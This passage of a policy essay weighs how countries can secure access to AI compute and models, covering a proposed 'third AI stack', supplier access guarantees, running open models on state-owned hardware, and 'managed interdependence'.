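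Some governments envision a more ambitious arrangement. Tanner and colleagues describe a "third AI stack", in which countries outside the United States and China each supply the parts they are good at. A group that included the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan would have the lithography, memory and factories. It would still lack a rival to Nvidia, and the US foreign direct product rule would cover any chip it made with American tools. Tanner and colleagues concede that some parts of the stack might remain dependent on others and that no single member would be sovereign. Members would owe one another access but would have no new claim to access from the United States.

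### Promises not to cut anyone off

A country that can't avoid depending on American suppliers can try to limit how suddenly it could lose access. Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent governments to negotiate standing assurances like those that already exist for energy and defence supplies. The US government would publish its criteria for cutting off access, consult before acting, exempt allies where it could, and provide a remedy if it broke these commitments. They also suggest fallback purchase rights, which would presumably let a country buy the hardware if it lost the service.

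Only governments can make the most important of these promises. Anthropic could promise a Brazilian bank six months' notice before ending its service, but a court would be unlikely to enforce that promise if an American order required the company to stop. Private contracts are better suited to ordinary commercial problems, such as a supplier going bankrupt or dropping a product. For the remaining risks, Woodward and Rogoyski advise large organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, keep an open model in reserve, and practise switching regularly.

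So far, formal assurances have tended to be commitments to the supplier's government about how the buyer will behave. Tanner and colleagues describe the 2024 partnership between Microsoft and G42, in which the Emirati side owns the physical infrastructure while Microsoft controls operations and compliance under an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. A buyer that accepts inspection without a comparable commitment about its supply gets only goodwill in return.

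Britain's experience shows that money does little to guarantee access. The country has committed £2 billion to expand its public AI computing twentyfold by 2030, and its Isambard-AI supercomputer helped that capacity grow about tenfold within a year. But Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. British users also lost access to Anthropic's models in June, along with everyone else. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the remaining danger for a country this well equipped is mainly diplomatic.

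An access guarantee meets the non-obstruction version of the claim, but only for governments that can negotiate one. The Netherlands can use ASML's lithography machines as leverage, while Senegal has nothing comparable. A guarantee also limits what the United States may do to restrict access but doesn't remove its motive for doing so. Its value therefore depends on whether anyone could enforce it in a crisis, when the United States would most want to break it.

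### Running models at home

Woodward and Rogoyski write that frontier training is "out of reach" for a country starting with little capability, and that trying would take money from things that protect the country better. By 2027, a single large training run is likely to cost more than a billion dollars.

They recommend "inference sovereignty" instead, which means running models for government and essential services on machines that the country controls. They estimate that the hardware would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. They also estimate a few million dollars to adapt an open model to a national language, and tens of millions a year for staff to test and operate the systems. The hardware estimate looks about right. Ten copies of Kimi K3, at 64 chips each, need 640 chips, which would cost $19 million to $32 million at the prices above.

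The plan depends on developers continuing to release open models, which is less certain than it was. In July 2026, after reports that the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese open models, a letter on behalf of 179 founders and companies urged officials to keep them available to American developers. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta joined a public statement in favour of open models. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from the episode that a ministry should keep its own copy of the model and the chips to run it, because a government can close a download site or a hosting service as easily as it can order a company to switch off a model, but nobody can remotely withdraw a file from the ministry's own disks.

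The ministry would have an ageing copy that could sort tax returns or translate court documents for years, but attackers would have newer models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a trailing capability as "a floor, not parity", so they still want governments to bargain for access to the best American models.

This approach makes the entitlement claim much smaller and harder to refuse. A country that only wants to run models needs others not to block its access to a few hundred chips. A seller needs a country licence to send 640 H100s to a Malaysian ministry, but a Chinese company may rent 758 of them in Johor without one. BIS has already decided that 758 H100s is not a "significant" number, even for the customers it worries about most. It would lose very little by exempting purchases below the same threshold for public bodies in Malaysia or Brazil, with a check against resale.

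### Managed interdependence

Tanner and colleagues fit most of these measures into one strategy, which they call "managed interdependence". They argue that no country can own everything AI needs, including minerals, electricity, chips, data, models and skilled people. Even the United States and China depend on other countries for some of it. They conclude that full independence is "structurally infeasible for almost any country" and that governments should choose which dependencies to reduce.

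They suggest asking four questions about each layer. Would a disruption there hold up everything else? Could the government improve its position within about three to five years? Are there other suppliers or designs? If dependence is unavoidable, can contracts, diversification or technical choices make it less dangerous?

Brazil needs chips to run AI services, but it can't build a leading chip industry by 2031. It can buy from Huawei as well as Nvidia, take delivery early, and write software that runs on both companies' chips. Public money would probably do more in applications, such as medical or farming tools in Portuguese, where Tanner and colleagues think most countries have their best chance of real control.

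Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to both institutions behind the report, and TSMC donates to Brookings. All five companies would lose if countries seriously tried to do without them. The institutions say donors don't influence their findings, and the central argument holds up independently, since Woodward and Rogoyski reach nearly the same conclusion. The report is weaker on coercion. Tanner and colleagues recommend contractual safeguards against dependence on a cloud company while "recognizing limits under geopolitical stress". They published this in February 2026, four months before the order on Anthropic's models showed what those limits were.

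Managed interdependence meets none of the three versions of the entitlement claim, because it treats access as something to negotiate rather than something owed. It doesn't remove the motive for rationing either, though a country with several suppliers suffers less when one of them refuses. The size of that benefit depends on what the country can offer in return. South Korea makes memory that Nvidia needs, so each side has a reason to keep the other supplied. Senegal, with less to offer, would still depend on its suppliers however carefully it chose them.
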